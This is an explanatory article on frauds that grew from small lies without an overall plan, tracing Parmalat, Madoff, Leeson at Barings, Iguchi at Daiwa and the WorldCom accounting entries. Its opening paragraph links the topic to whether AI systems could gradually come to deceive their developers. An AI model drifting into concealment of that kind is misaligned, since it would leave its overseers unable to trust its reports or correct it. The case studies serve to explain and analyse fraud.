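# Long-running frauds that grew step by step instead of being planned

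## What it means for a fraud to grow without a plan

A long-running fraud is a deception about money that one person or a group keeps up for years, through many sets of accounts, audits and conversations with people who trust them. Some offenders say they had no plan, but told one lie to get past a bad year and then needed another. Criminologists and accounting researchers have described cases that fit this claim. Long-running frauds still tend to look planned to someone who studies them after they collapse, because the false figures agree with one another, forged documents support the figures, and everyone outside has heard the same story. Whether such a fraud can grow without a plan also matters to people who ask whether AI systems could come to deceive their developers.

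### The terms

*International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), issued by the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing rules, defines *fraud* as an intentional act that uses deception "to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage". For example, a dealer commits fraud by winding back a car's odometer and selling the car as nearly new. In *Forensic Accounting and Fraud Examination*, Kranacher (2010) lists four elements of fraud under common law: a material false statement, knowledge that it was false when the speaker made it, a victim who relied on it, and damage that followed from the reliance.

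*Intent* means knowing that a statement is false and meaning others to rely on it. For example, a fund manager might tell clients he has bought shares, knowing he hasn't, so that they will leave their money with him. Recklessness also counts, since Reurink (2018) defines financial fraud to include misleading others "deliberately or recklessly". Ignorance is therefore a weak defence for a director who signs accounts he has deliberately avoided reading.

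A *misstatement* is a false figure or claim in accounts or in what investors are told, whether intentional or not. A clerk who accidentally enters the same sale twice has made one, and so has a finance director who invents a sale. The IAASB distinguishes fraud from error only by whether the action behind the misstatement was intentional. An auditor may suspect fraud but does not decide whether it legally occurred.

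*Earnings management* means bringing reported profit close to a target through choices that accounting rules allow. A company about to narrowly miss its forecast might, within reason, lower its estimate of how many customers will fail to pay. Some researchers use the phrase for worse conduct, as when Schrand and Zechman (2012) apply it to intentional misstatements in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*.

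In a *Ponzi scheme*, the organizer pays earlier investors with later investors' money and calls the payments profits. When a client asks for the $10 that her $100 has supposedly earned, the organizer takes it from the next client's deposit. The scheme is named after Charles Ponzi, who in the 1920s promised investors a 50% return within a few months on what he said was a trade in international mail coupons. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains in *Ponzi schemes* that these schemes need a constant flow of new money and tend to collapse when the organizer can't recruit enough new investors or when many investors cash out together.

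The *concealed gap* is the difference between what the books or statements claim and what is there. If a fund's statements add up to $100 million and its bank account holds $40 million, the gap is $60 million. It is a good measure of how far a fraud has gone, because the people inside must fill, hide or explain away that amount each time somebody checks.

### Drifted and designed

A *designed fraud* is one whose deception somebody planned before approaching the first victim. A clear example is the bankruptcy scam, which Department of Justice Canada's *A Typology of Profit-Driven Crimes* describes step by step. An entrepreneur takes control of a company with a good credit rating, buys stock on credit and, as part of the plan, trades normally for long enough to qualify for a bank loan as well. He then quickly builds up the stock, sells it for cash on the black market, hides the money and declares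 bankruptcy. A designed fraud can still be badly planned. A NZ Herald piece on the criminologist Michael Levi describes a German immigrant in nineteenth-century London who ordered 144 glass eyes on credit without intending to pay, then found that there was no market for them.

A *drifted fraud* grows from a smaller falsehood, with no plan for the whole at the start. In *The Phantom Capitalists*, a book mostly about planned bankruptcies, Levi (2008) calls these cases slippery-slope frauds, meaning deceptions that spiral while somebody tries, with absurd optimism, to rescue a business that is already insolvent. He told a newspaper that normally honest people begin to tell white lies, or leave things out, to keep the business going.

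Planned and unplanned frauds are two ends of a range. An owner may plan one false quarter in detail and give no thought to a second. A trader may drift for two years, realize he can't recover his losses, and plan carefully from then on. Elaborate methods late in a fraud are therefore poor evidence that it was planned from the start. Campana's *When rationality fails* uses Levi's category to explain Parmalat, the Italian dairy company that collapsed in December 2003 after a fraud of some €14 billion. By the end, its executives had forged bank statements, invented a hedge fund and booked fictitious sales of powdered milk to Cuba, but Campana argues that the fraud began as a way out of a difficult situation.

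A fraud can be fully deliberate without having an overall plan, because each part of the legal definition applies to a single statement at the time it is made. The speaker must know that the statement is false, but he need not have foreseen the next one. Similarly, someone can borrow on one credit card to pay off another every month for ten years, on purpose each time, without ever having decided to spend ten years in debt.

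Bernard Madoff, a New York money manager, ran a Ponzi scheme until his arrest in December 2008. In CBS News' *Full Text* of the statement he made when pleading guilty, he admits knowing that his conduct was criminal, but says that when he began he believed it "would end shortly". He also admits hiding the fraud by having false trade confirmations sent to clients, lying under oath to SEC staff in May 2006, and wiring money between New York and London to make it look as if he were trading. If he was honest about his expectations, he took these steps deliberately but had not planned them when he began.

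### Start, knowledge and design

People who disagree about when a fraud began are often talking about different events. Some mean the day the first false figure went into the books. Others mean the day somebody knew the figure was false, or the day somebody intended the large, lasting deception that eventually came to light.

A fraud can start well before the manager knows that his figures are wrong. Schrand and Zechman read the SEC's enforcement releases on 49 companies and concluded that in 36 of them the trouble began with an optimistic misstatement that was not necessarily deliberate. A manager who expects a good year makes generous estimates and believes them. When the good year fails to arrive, he must either reveal the overstatement or repeat it in a larger amount. The SEC pursues the repeats, which are intentional. In these 36 cases the median misstatement grew by 18% from the first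 year to the second and by 26% from the second to the third, though the last figure rests on few companies because many cases had ended by then. The managers' beliefs are inferred, partly from the fact that the companies were still hiring while their results declined, which suggests that managers were confident about the future and not only about escaping notice.

Schrand and Zechman label the other 13 cases frauds, but they sorted cases by motive. A case went into the fraud group if the SEC's releases pointed to personal gain as the main purpose and the SEC made at least one executive hand money back. Such evidence helps a plaintiff in an American court establish a "strong inference" of intent. But people can act out of greed without a plan, so the 13 cases are not a count of designed frauds. Schrand and Zechman (2011), summarizing the same research, put Enron in the fraud group, while Campana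 cites a study in which Malcolm Salter traces Enron's fall to hubris and recklessness and denies that premeditated crime was at the root. They could both be right, since Schrand and Zechman were judging intent and Salter was judging whether the fraud was designed.

People in the same company can learn of a fraud at different times. Fausto Tonna, a former chief financial officer of Parmalat, said that the company began altering its balance sheet in 1994. In the autumn of 2003, Parmalat's top executives told a newly appointed chief financial officer how they had "patched up" the balance sheet and that they expected the method to go on working. He apparently first learned of the practice at that meeting, and he resigned.

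There may be no date when a fraud was designed. A bankruptcy scammer plans the fraud before doing anything else. In a fraud that grew step by step, the plan may come late, when an insider gives up on rescue and organizes the fraud for the long run. Or there may never be a plan, and an investigator looking for its author won't find one.

### Four questions to ask of a case

Four questions help to place a given fraud on the range.

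1. What was the first false statement?
2. What problem did it solve?
3. What made the next one necessary?
4. Was there a way out, or an exit plan?

Parmalat is a convenient test case. If Tonna is right, the company's first false statement was its 1994 balance sheet, which followed a crisis in its South American subsidiaries and badly overoptimistic sales targets. Campana finds the date plausible because the cash that the company claimed to hold rose steadily from 1996, and much of that cash never existed.

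Parmalat grew fast and earned little, so its founder, Calisto Tanzi, needed outside capital. According to Tonna, Tanzi would not let his family's stake fall below 51%. With honest accounts, he would probably have had to choose between growing the company and keeping control of it.

Parmalat needed each new falsehood because it depended on borrowing. It raised €11.5 billion through 50 bond issues and 38 private placements between 1994 and 2003, and lenders had to keep believing its balance sheet. The fraud also cost money to maintain. PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) reconstructed where €14.2 billion of debt had gone and found that the largest share, 46%, went to payments to bondholders, bank charges, and taxes. The taxes came to almost €1 billion, most of it on profits that Parmalat had never made.

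Tanzi had ways out, including an offer of some €400 million from Kraft that he turned down in 1988, before any known fraud. Tonna testified that Tanzi also refused to put fresh capital into the company in 1996, 2000 and 2002. There is less evidence that Tanzi had a plan for ending the fraud. Tonna said Tanzi conceived a shell company in the Cayman Islands, later central to the fraud, as "a temporary remedy" while they looked for a lasting one. Campana interprets this as escalation of commitment, the habit of putting more into a failing course of action because one has already chosen it.

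An exit plan is probably the best sign that a fraud was designed from the start. A bankruptcy scammer knows from the first day how the fraud will end and who will have the money, whereas Tanzi seems only to have hoped that the company would recover. This isn't proof that he had no plan, since people can plan frauds badly, but someone who designed a scheme carefully would probably have planned how to end it.

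### Who supplies the answers

Nearly everybody in a position to answer these questions has a reason to prefer one date over another.

Offenders who confess usually benefit from saying that the fraud began late and was meant to be temporary. Madoff dated his fraud to the early 1990s. CNNMoney's *Inside the Madoff courtroom* (2009) describes him reading a six-page prepared statement and presenting himself as an accidental Ponzi schemer. ABA Journal's *Judge Accepts Madoff Guilty Plea, Revokes Bail* reports that government lawyers put the start in the 1980s. By Madoff's date, more of his career had been honest, and he was also careful to describe the businesses his brother and sons managed as legitimate. A commentator in Los Angeles Times' *‘Sorry’ is not enough, Madoff’s victims say* thought he pleaded guilty to get fifteen years instead of twenty-five. Tanzi likewise told an appeal court in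 2012 that a "state of exaltation" had hidden the group's real condition from him. He may have been sincere, but he was also speaking to his judges. Still, it's hard to do without offenders' accounts, because only they can report what they expected at the outset.

Trial testimony is biased in a different way. An insider who testifies about his boss benefits from saying the idea came from above, and much of what Campana can report about Tanzi's decisions comes from Tonna, who had run the company's finances. Prosecutors tend to favor an early start date and a single scheme, which means more victims and makes the fraud look more planned.

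Forensic accountants can often date a false entry precisely, but they can't tell from it what the person who made it was thinking. Their clients can have an interest in the date. A liquidator who can claim back whatever the company paid out after the fraud began will want an early start date. Forensic accountants also disagree about amounts. PwC estimated that the Tanzis diverted €2.3 billion from Parmalat, roughly half of which it could not trace to a final destination. Another forensic report, by Stefania Chiaruttini, put the figure at about €930 million over 13 years, and Italian investigators who went through the family's bank accounts estimated the strictly personal diversions at about €30 million. The choice of figure affects how one explains the fraud. Judges in Bologna spoke of Tanzi's greed as "an incurable disease". Campana points out that much of the traceable money went into loss-making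 family businesses and a football club, and explains the affair as Tanzi's refusal to lose control of what he had built. His explanation seems to fit the traced money better, but the untraced half leaves room for doubt.

Official inquiries have the widest access to documents and witnesses, but the officials may be judging their own side. Italy's market regulator first began scrutinizing Parmalat in March 2003, nine months before the company collapsed, and Campana says the regulator had disregarded several earlier warnings. A regulator in that position looks better if the fraud was recent, or too cleverly designed for anyone to have caught.

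Some frauds never reach a courtroom. Levi, Button and Whitty (2017), in *Economic Crime*, drew on police interviews with 16 imprisoned fraudsters and 126 survey responses from police officers. They acknowledge that the prisoners were people the authorities had chosen to pursue and managed to convict, that the prisoners may have been eager to please, and that the officers were not independent observers. The evidence is probably even less complete for frauds that grew without a plan. A manager who overstates one year's profit, gets the good year he was hoping for and quietly corrects the books leaves no case file. The record therefore covers people whose hopes were wrong, but doesn't show how many similar small falsehoods came to nothing.

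## Hidden trading losses at Barings and Daiwa

In 1995 Barings and Daiwa Bank each learned that a single trader had been hiding losses for years. Nick Leeson lost £827 million at Barings, which collapsed. Toshihide Iguchi lost $1.1 billion at Daiwa, which survived but had to close its American business. Both men worked far from head office, and both frauds seem to have begun with a loss so small that admitting it would have led, at worst, to someone losing their job.

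### Leeson and account 88888

Barings, founded in 1762, was Britain's oldest merchant bank. In April 1992 it moved Leeson to Singapore, where a subsidiary was about to start trading on SIMEX, the local futures exchange. He had joined the bank as a clerk in settlements, the department that records trades and makes sure payments are made. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Because the trader puts down only a small deposit, a modest move in the price can cost him many times that amount. The exchange also collects losses as they arise, so a losing trader has to keep finding cash.

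Leeson's official business was much safer than that. At first he carried out orders for other Barings companies and their clients. Later he also bought contracts on one exchange while selling matching ones on another, to profit from tiny price differences between Singapore and Japan.

Leeson opened an error account numbered 88888 on 3 July 1992, according to Kong's *Collapse of Barings*. Brokers use these accounts to hold mistakes, such as a purchase that should have been a sale, until they can reverse the trade and book the small gain or loss. Leeson used the account for unauthorized trades and left it out of the reports he sent to London.

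Leeson needed the account to show a zero balance on any date when somebody might check it. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of a High Court judgment about the auditors, explains how he did this. At the end of September 1992 he had London send a payment that arrived on 1 October, and he recorded it as received the day before. He did the same in December. From February 1993 he usually had staff make false entries on the last day of the month and reverse them the next day. He also sold options, collecting fees up front in return for covering the buyers if prices moved a long way. The fees cancelled the deficit, but each option added to what he might owe later.

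Leeson also needed real money, because he couldn't pay the exchange with false entries. The Singapore office collected larger deposits from its customers than it had to pass on to SIMEX, and he spent the difference. By early 1994 that was no longer enough, so he began asking Barings in London for dollars without linking the requests to any particular customer, and London sent the money.

Nick Leeson's hidden loss at Barings was a little over £2 million at the end of 1992, according to Crime + Investigation's *Nick Leeson*, and £23 million at the end of 1993, according to *How account 88888 sank Britain's oldest bank*, a set of extracts from his memoir. He lost another £185 million in 1994, bringing the total to £208 million. The Singapore inspectors gave a lower total for the end of 1994, S$373.9 million, or about £160 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings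 Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) puts the loss at £827 million on 27 February 1995, the day after Barings collapsed, and at £927 million including the costs of closing his positions. The whole group had about £350 million of capital.

### Leeson's story and the two inquiries

Leeson told the BBC interviewer David Frost in 1995 that he had been protecting a colleague. He said London had wanted an error account in Singapore so that mistakes would not attract the attention of British regulators. After a couple of months London took the errors back and the account fell dormant. He revived it in September 1992, as Hellier reported in *'Act of kindness' led to Barings' fall*, to hide a £20,000 mistake by an inexperienced trader who was helping out at a busy time. "I felt very sorry for the girl," The Independent quoted him as saying, and he said he did not want her to lose her job. Leeson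 was in a German jail at the time, and his solicitor had arranged the interview as part of a campaign to have him tried in Britain instead of Singapore.

Two official inquiries reported in 1995. The Bank of England's inquiry produced the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank*, and Leeson declined to co-operate with it. In Singapore, the finance minister appointed two accountants, Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, as inspectors. Neither inquiry disproved the claim that the account began with other people's mistakes. Kong, who relies heavily on the inspectors, also says that Leeson opened it for errors by inexperienced staff. Most of what Leeson says happened next is more doubtful.

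When Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, presented the Board's findings to Parliament, he said that Leeson had begun concealing things almost as soon as he started in Singapore (Hansard, 1995). The inspectors likewise dated the start of his false month-end entries to July 1992, when Leeson says he had not yet hidden anything.

The inspectors also found that the account had lost S$8.8 million, roughly £3 million, by the end of September 1992. The colleague's £20,000 error explains almost none of that loss. If Leeson first misused the account that month to hide her error, he lost about 150 times as much on something else within weeks. If he began earlier, her error was not the first thing he concealed.

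Leeson and the inquiries also disagree about his method. In his memoir, Leeson says he covered the 1992 losses with his own commission income and needed large fictitious trades only from July 1994. The High Court found misdated payments in 1992, and the inspectors found fictitious trades from May 1993, with prices and quantities adjusted so that he appeared to have made matched, profitable deals.

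The adjusted prices matter most for judging Leeson's motive. To hide his losses, he only needed the books to come out at zero, but he also shifted profit from account 88888 to his official trades, which made Barings think he was a star trader. By his own estimate, the bank credited him with more than £10 million of profit for 1993, and The Independent reported that he was due a £450,000 bonus for 1994. The Herald reported the view of Eddie George, governor of the Bank of England, that there was no evidence Leeson had gained personally. That seems fair if it means that he didn't steal, but his pay and his standing at the bank depended on the false profits.

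### Iguchi and the missing bonds

According to *Daiwa Bank Time-Line*, Iguchi joined Daiwa's New York branch as a clerk in 1976 and became a trader in US government bonds in 1984, although federal regulators put the start of the losses in 1983. There is little evidence about his first hidden loss, but it was evidently a tiny fraction of the later losses, and he covered it by selling bonds he had no right to sell.

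The branch held its own and its customers' bonds at another bank, Bankers Trust. Time's *A Blown Billion* reports that when Iguchi lost money, he sold some of these bonds and forged documents to make the sales look authorized. Daiwa's books still listed the bonds, so he forged the statements from Bankers Trust to match. His version for the end of July 1995 showed $4.6 billion of securities when the true figure was $3.5 billion, The Independent reported, and the authorities based their $1.1 billion figure on the difference. The owners of the missing bonds still expected interest, so old losses kept costing money. The Japan Times' *Daiwa's rogue trader dreams of a return* (2000) reports 30,000 unauthorized deals over 12 years, or about ten every working day.

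In July 1995 Iguchi confessed in a letter to Daiwa's president, Akira Fujita. He did not expect the bank to hand him over to prosecutors. American Banker's *Daiwa Said to Cover Up $1B Trading Loss* reports that, according to the US indictment of Daiwa, he also proposed in the letter that the loss be hidden, and executives agreed. In another letter, dated 24 July and quoted in Time's *Booting Out the Bank*, he wrote that there was "zero possibility" of federal inspectors discovering the loss if the bank bought back some of the bonds. On 18 September, Daiwa told the Federal Reserve about the loss.

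When Iguchi pleaded guilty that October, he said that at least two of his managers had urged him to continue the cover-up after he confessed (Los Angeles Times, 1995). In a book he wrote in prison, which the paper covered in *Jailed Trader Writes Tell-All Book*, he said the New York managers knew so little about trading that he made unauthorized $100 million deals by phone in front of them. His account is compatible with the indictment, since he could have suggested the cover-up and then found his superiors keener on it than he was. Daiwa pleaded guilty in February 1996 and paid a $340 million fine.

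Iguchi also had reason to expect the bank to keep quiet. In October 1995 Daiwa admitted to New York regulators that it had hidden an earlier $97 million loss at its American trust company by moving it to a company in the Cayman Islands. Head office had told its American managers not to inform regulators, and Daiwa seems to have admitted this only because Iguchi's letter mentioned it. His letter therefore contained something like an exit plan, but he wrote it about twelve years after his first loss.

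Iguchi embezzled from Daiwa as well as hiding losses, so Time's remark that he seemed to want nothing for himself is not quite right. The court ordered him to repay the bank $570,000 for two embezzlements dating to 1988. That is very little beside the $1.1 billion he lost, and it doesn't explain the fraud.

### One person in charge of trades and records

Banks normally have one group make trades and another record and settle them, so that someone else's records can expose a trader who lies about a deal. Leeson ran both trading and settlement in Singapore. He wrote that the settlements staff would do anything he asked, and that he could operate on "both sides of the balance sheet". Iguchi traded bonds and also controlled the records of the bonds in custody. Their control over the records allowed both men to use simple methods. Leeson recorded his losses in an account that London did not examine,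 while Iguchi left the sales out of the records altogether.

Superiors at both banks knew that Leeson and Iguchi each held two jobs that should have been separate. Barings' internal auditors warned in the summer of 1994 that Leeson should not run both operations, but the bank left him in place because of his experience and his profits. Federal examiners told Daiwa to take one of the two jobs away from Iguchi, and a senior official falsely replied in writing that it had done so. For an examination in 1992, the branch had moved its traders to another office and disguised the trading room as a storage area to hide trading that the Japanese finance ministry had not approved there. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, later told the Senate that "some clues were missed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1995).

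Combining the two jobs does not by itself produce a fraud. The High Court judge in the Barings case noted that the arrangement was usual among small brokers in Singapore, and thought it raised the risk only slightly. Both frauds also depended on other people not checking with an outsider. In January 1995 auditors found a hole of about £50 million in Leeson's accounts. He said that Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, an American firm, owed the money, and forged the supporting papers with scissors, glue and a fax machine. One, supposedly from the firm's managing director, carried the header "Nick and Lisa" because Leeson had faxed it from home. A settlements manager in London offered to telephone the firm, but her superiors told her not to, and nobody else called.

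When Barings staff went through Nick Leeson's records in his absence, they traced the missing money to account 88888 in about 90 minutes. At Daiwa, a single direct enquiry to Bankers Trust revealed the shortfall.

It is less clear how much Leeson's superiors knew. The daily margin file that Singapore sent to London included account 88888, and SIMEX had raised the account in letters to his supervisors. The inspectors concluded that senior managers who denied knowing about the account had been grossly negligent or wilfully blind. In 1996 Singapore's investigators dropped their inquiries into four men, including two of Leeson's supervisors, because they did not have enough grounds to charge them.

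### Why doubling looked like the way back

Suppose a trader stakes £1 million on an even bet and doubles his stake after each loss. The first win recovers his losses and leaves him £1 million ahead, so he fails only if he runs out of money first. If he can afford eight bets, his chance of losing all eight is 1 in 256, but he would then lose £255 million. His average gain is zero, yet he feels the method works because it nearly always has so far.

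Leeson says he once managed to recover his losses. By July 1993 he was hiding a £6 million loss, which he turned into a profit by doubling up his trades, according to Treasury Today. But in the Frost interview he had said he recovered the money by May, and the High Court summary calls the account "consistently loss-making", so he may have exaggerated the episode. If it happened, it counts against the idea that he was trapped. He had nothing left to hide, yet he was using the account again the following Monday, which he described as an addiction.

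By 1994 Leeson was probably right that ordinary trading could not recover his losses. Profits from tiny price differences between two exchanges would not quickly add up to tens of millions of pounds, and he had inflated even those profits. Only a large one-way bet could close the gap. The bet was also attractive because discovery meant dismissal and probably prison whether the gap was £50 million or £200 million. A further loss would barely worsen his punishment, while a win would get him out of trouble. Barings bore nearly all of the extra risk, and the cash it supplied let him keep raising the stake.

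In January 1995 Nick Leeson was betting that the Nikkei, the main index of Japanese shares, would stay above 19,000. An earthquake hit Kobe on the 17th, and by the 23rd the index had fallen to 17,785, but he bought more. The positions he reported to Barings were supposed to be matched by opposite ones on another exchange, as *Not Just One Man* explains, but the Nikkei contracts he was hiding in account 88888 were simply a bet that the index would rise. He lost £208 million in the first two and a half years and another £619 million in the next eight weeks, by which time Barings had no money left to send.

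Traders can also try to win back losses without hiding anything from their bosses. In 1984, Daiwa's trust company lost $31 million through unauthorized trading. When Daiwa's officers found out, they authorized more trading in the hope of winning the money back. By September 1987 they had tripled the loss to $97 million.

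## WorldCom: how a profit target turned into false accounts

Leeson and Iguchi could each hide a loss alone because they controlled their own records. At WorldCom, an American telephone company, the false entries passed through at least three accounting departments, and several people refused to make them. The company still made more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries between 1999 and early 2002 so it could report the results its executives had promised.

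Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive, built WorldCom by buying other companies with its shares, so he needed the share price to keep rising. In 1998 he bought MCI, whose revenue was more than two and a half times WorldCom's. Antitrust objections stopped his next big merger, with Sprint, in 2000. The industry then slowed, but he kept promising investors double-digit growth. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), written by three directors who were new to the board, gives the fullest account of what followed. They could not interview Ebbers, the chief financial officer Scott Sullivan, the controller David Myers, or Buford Yates, who ran the General Accounting department.

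### The ratio investors watched

*Line costs* were what WorldCom paid to carry a call from start to finish. When a customer in Chicago phoned Paris, WorldCom paid the local telephone company in Chicago and a telephone company in France. These costs made up about half of WorldCom's expenses.

Analysts followed the ratio of line costs to revenue. A rise from 42% to 50% would cut what WorldCom had left for everything else from 58 cents of each dollar of sales to 50 cents. Quarterly revenue averaged about $8.5 billion, so each percentage point changed quarterly profit by about $85 million. Throughout 2001, WorldCom told investors that the ratio was holding at about 42%, when it was usually above 50%.

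WorldCom's underlying problem began in the late 1990s, when it signed long leases on other companies' lines because it expected traffic to grow very fast. By mid-2000 much of that capacity was idle, and WorldCom faced heavy penalties if it broke the leases.

### Two ways to move a cost

Carriers often sent their bills months after a call. WorldCom's accountants estimated each bill in advance, counted it as an expense at once, and recorded the unpaid amount as a *reserve*, which the company called an accrual. If the bills came to less than the estimate, the accountants were supposed to release the surplus, which lowered reported line costs in the quarter of the release.

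Suppose a company has $100 million of revenue in a quarter, $50 million of line costs and $40 million of other costs. Its profit is $10 million and its ratio of line costs to revenue is 50%. If it releases $8 million of reserves, it reports line costs of $42 million and a profit of $18 million. This is fine if the old estimates were too high. But if the carriers' bills arrive, the company has nothing set aside to pay them, and the $8 million becomes an expense in a later quarter. To report 42% again in that quarter, the accountants would have to reduce reported line costs by $16 million.

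The second method is to treat a cost as an asset. When a company buys equipment with a four-year life, it *capitalizes* the price, meaning that it records an asset and charges part of the price against profit each quarter instead of all of it immediately. If our company records $8 million of line costs as equipment, its profit again rises to $18 million, but extra depreciation then reduces profit by $0.5 million in each of sixteen quarters. If it does this every quarter for a year, it has $32 million of false assets and $2 million a quarter of extra depreciation. Since depreciation isn't part of line costs, the ratio still looks healthy. But fees for carrying last month's calls buy nothing lasting, so accounting rules require a company to count them as an expense immediately.

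### Using up the reserves

The early releases of international reserves had some support. In October 1999, after the third quarter had ended, Ronald Lomenzo, who oversaw the accounting for international line costs, asked a subordinate, Robert Scesa, to release $27 million. Scesa thought he had about that much to spare because rates for calls to India and Mexico had changed. For the fourth quarter, Myers asked for a release of about $300 million the day before WorldCom announced its results. Scesa could support $60 million of it. He justified the other $239 million by a general understanding that MCI's reserves had been too large when WorldCom acquired it, and the only paperwork was a Post-it note with the figure on it.

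In April 2000 Myers wanted another $370 million from the reserves, and this time Scesa thought there was no arguable basis for it. Lomenzo questioned the request in a voicemail to Sullivan, who replied that the international numbers were "absolutely killing us" and that a model showed the company as a whole had set aside too much. Beresford and colleagues found no such model. Another manager, Timothy Schneberger, refused to make the entry or give out the account number, so General Accounting got the number from a junior analyst and made the entry itself. A further release of $374 million followed that summer. Lomenzo believed the two releases had left his reserves about $740 million short. In July 2001 Sullivan let him start rebuilding them at $4 million a month, which would have taken 15 years.

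The managers of domestic line costs had been manipulating reserves more gently. At MCI, where they had worked before, they were used to keeping surplus reserves and releasing them gradually to smooth out results. Accounting rules forbid this, but the managers considered it conservative. Charles Wasserott, who ran the group, objected to Myers and Yates mostly because they were using up the surplus too quickly. He also helped them find more. WorldCom normally kept reserves for 24 months in case a carrier corrected its bill, and he suggested cutting this to 12. The group later cut it to 90 days. WorldCom's auditors, Arthur Andersen, knew of both changes.

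In October 2000 senior management found that WorldCom's third-quarter results had missed analysts' forecasts, according to the SEC's complaint against two of the accountants involved. General Accounting then cut reported line costs by $828 million. It took $391 million from a head-office reserve that the line-cost managers could not see, $281 million from money set aside for tax, $127 million from the allowance for customers who would not pay, and $29 million from a reserve for consumption taxes. The use of the bad-debt money is especially hard to defend because WorldCom had just announced a $685 million charge, much of it for bankrupt internet companies that owed it money, and it quietly used part of that charge to lower its reported line costs.

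For the fourth quarter, the accountants took another $407 million from tax reserves, along with smaller sums from elsewhere. By the end of 2000, too little was left to continue on that scale.

### Recording phone bills as equipment

In July 2000 Tony Minert, a manager in General Accounting, had already suggested the next method, which was to treat the cost of unused lines as an asset until they earned revenue. Yates told Myers he couldn't see "a logical path" for it. Myers agreed, and they turned Minert down.

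In early 2001 Sullivan and Myers told the managers responsible for line costs to get the ratio back to 41%, the level reported for the first quarter of 2000. The managers thought this was impossible, because WorldCom had reached 41% by releasing $493 million of reserves. Myers confirmed that he meant the published figure, so they would have needed real savings large enough to match a false number. On 17 April they reported that they had failed and that the ratio was heading for about 50%, but nine days later WorldCom announced a ratio of 42%.

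Meanwhile, General Accounting had moved $771 million out of line costs. Troy Normand, a director in the department, told a manager that they were "parking" most of it in one asset account until they worked out where it should go. The department eventually recorded $544 million as construction in progress and covered the remaining $227 million with a reserve meant for an ocean cable.

Each new entry took work to hide. In August 2001, when Andersen was planning to examine construction in progress, the director of Property Accounting moved the $544 million out and divided it into ten assets of $54.4 million each. Employees said the label on these assets, "SS Capacity", stood for Scott Sullivan. Senior management also had the 2001 budget for line costs retroactively cut by $2.7 billion so that nobody would ask why spending was so far below it. If WorldCom had not capitalized these costs, it would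 have reported a pre-tax loss in three of the five quarters from the start of 2001.

### The amounts, and why the totals differ

The table gives the improper reductions in line costs, in millions of dollars, for the quarters to which they applied.

| Quarter | Reserve releases and other adjustments | Recorded as assets | Total, Beresford and colleagues | SEC complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 1999 | 40 | – | 40 | – |
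| Q3 1999 | 131 | – | 131 | – |
| Q4 1999 | 329 | – | 329 | – |
| Q1 2000 | 493 | – | 493 | – |
| Q2 2000 | 679 | – | 679 | – |
| Q3 2000 | 828 | – | 828 | 828 |
| Q4 2000 | 797 | – | 797 | at least 407 |
| Q1 2001 | 227 | 544 | 771 | 771 |
| Q2 2001 | 50 | 560 | 610 | 560 |
| Q3 2001 | – | 743 | 743 | 743 |
| Q4 2001 | 100 | 841 | 941 | 941 |
| Q1 2002 | – | 818 | 818 | 818 |
| Total | 3,674 | 3,506 | 7,180 | – |

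The SEC's quarterly figures differ partly because the agency counted only the tax reserves for the fourth quarter of 2000. It also described all of the $771 million and $941 million as capitalized, although part of each amount ended up as a release of reserves.

The reported total grew as investigators looked further back and at more kinds of entry. In June 2002 the SEC accused WorldCom of overstating its profits by $3.055 billion in 2001 and $797 million in early 2002. Almost all of this came from capitalized costs. In August the company found another $3.3 billion, according to CRN's *WorldCom Restatement May Exceed $9 Billion, SEC Broadens Charges*. CNN/Money's *WorldCom charges broadened* (2002) reported that the total was over $9 billion by November. The directors' final count was $9.25 billion, made up of $7.33 billion of line costs, $958 million of revenue and $963 million of other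 items. This is slightly more than the amount by which profit was overstated, because some of the revenue entries only moved money from one heading to another. News reports from the trials used $11 billion, which is more than the directors' count even with the $1.1 billion of further revenue entries they called questionable.

### Vinson and Normand

Betty Vinson joined WorldCom in 1996 as a midlevel accountant. By 2000 she and Normand both worked for Yates. When Vinson pleaded guilty in October 2002, she said that her bosses had ordered her two years earlier to misstate $800 million and that she was "very concerned" about it, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Two former WorldCom execs plead guilty in accounting fraud*.

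Vinson and Normand both wrote resignation letters, according to a Jackson Free Press interview about the fraud. Sullivan asked them to think of the company as an aircraft carrier with its planes still in the air, and said they could leave once all the planes had landed. The interviewee thought they had told themselves in that first quarter that they would falsify the accounts only once. They also worried about supporting their families, since jobs that paid as well were scarce around Jackson, Mississippi. At Ebbers's trial, Vinson testified that she felt she would lose her job if she refused, CBS News reported.

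Vinson had probably helped before October 2000. Beresford and colleagues heard that a junior analyst gave her the account number that April, after she said she had spoken to Schneberger. In the second quarter, David Schneeman, the acting finance chief of a WorldCom subsidiary, refused Myers's demand that he release $50 million of reserves, so Vinson made the entry at head office. Her alarm in October could still have been genuine, because that entry was far larger and she may have believed Sullivan's claim that the company had plenty in reserve. But by then she had seen other people refuse.

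Over time, Vinson and Normand did more than reluctantly enter the numbers they were given. In the same month as the $828 million entry, Normand set up a reserve account of his own, and he later jokingly warned a colleague not to touch his "secret" reserve. Vinson opened a similar account about two months later. Accountants moved hundreds of millions of dollars through each account, some of it to improve profit. Outsiders don't know how far their bosses directed this, because the two talked to the directors' investigators only about accounting procedures. WorldCom promoted both of them in January 2002.

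Other employees' refusals made little difference, because General Accounting could change the ledger itself and Sullivan needed only one willing person with access. Normand refused to ask his staff to make the entry for the first quarter of 2002, and the director of Property Accounting also refused. Vinson made it two weeks later. Normand told colleagues at the end of May that he was leaving because he was uncomfortable with the entries. None of the people who heard this, including Vinson, Yates and Myers, told internal audit or the board.

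### What Ebbers knew

The strongest evidence against Ebbers comes from Sullivan, who pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution, and whose account the federal appeals court recounted in *458 F.3d 110*. In autumn 2000 Sullivan told Ebbers that they should warn investors about poor results, and Ebbers refused. Sullivan then said meeting expectations would take an improper adjustment to revenue. Ebbers answered that they had "to hit our numbers". Sullivan had his staff add to revenue $133 million of penalties for customers who used less than they had contracted for, although he doubted WorldCom would ever collect them. Ebbers repeated his demand when he heard that line costs would be almost $1 billion over, according to Brownstone Law's *Federal White Collar Crime Appeals* (2019), which reprints the opinion.

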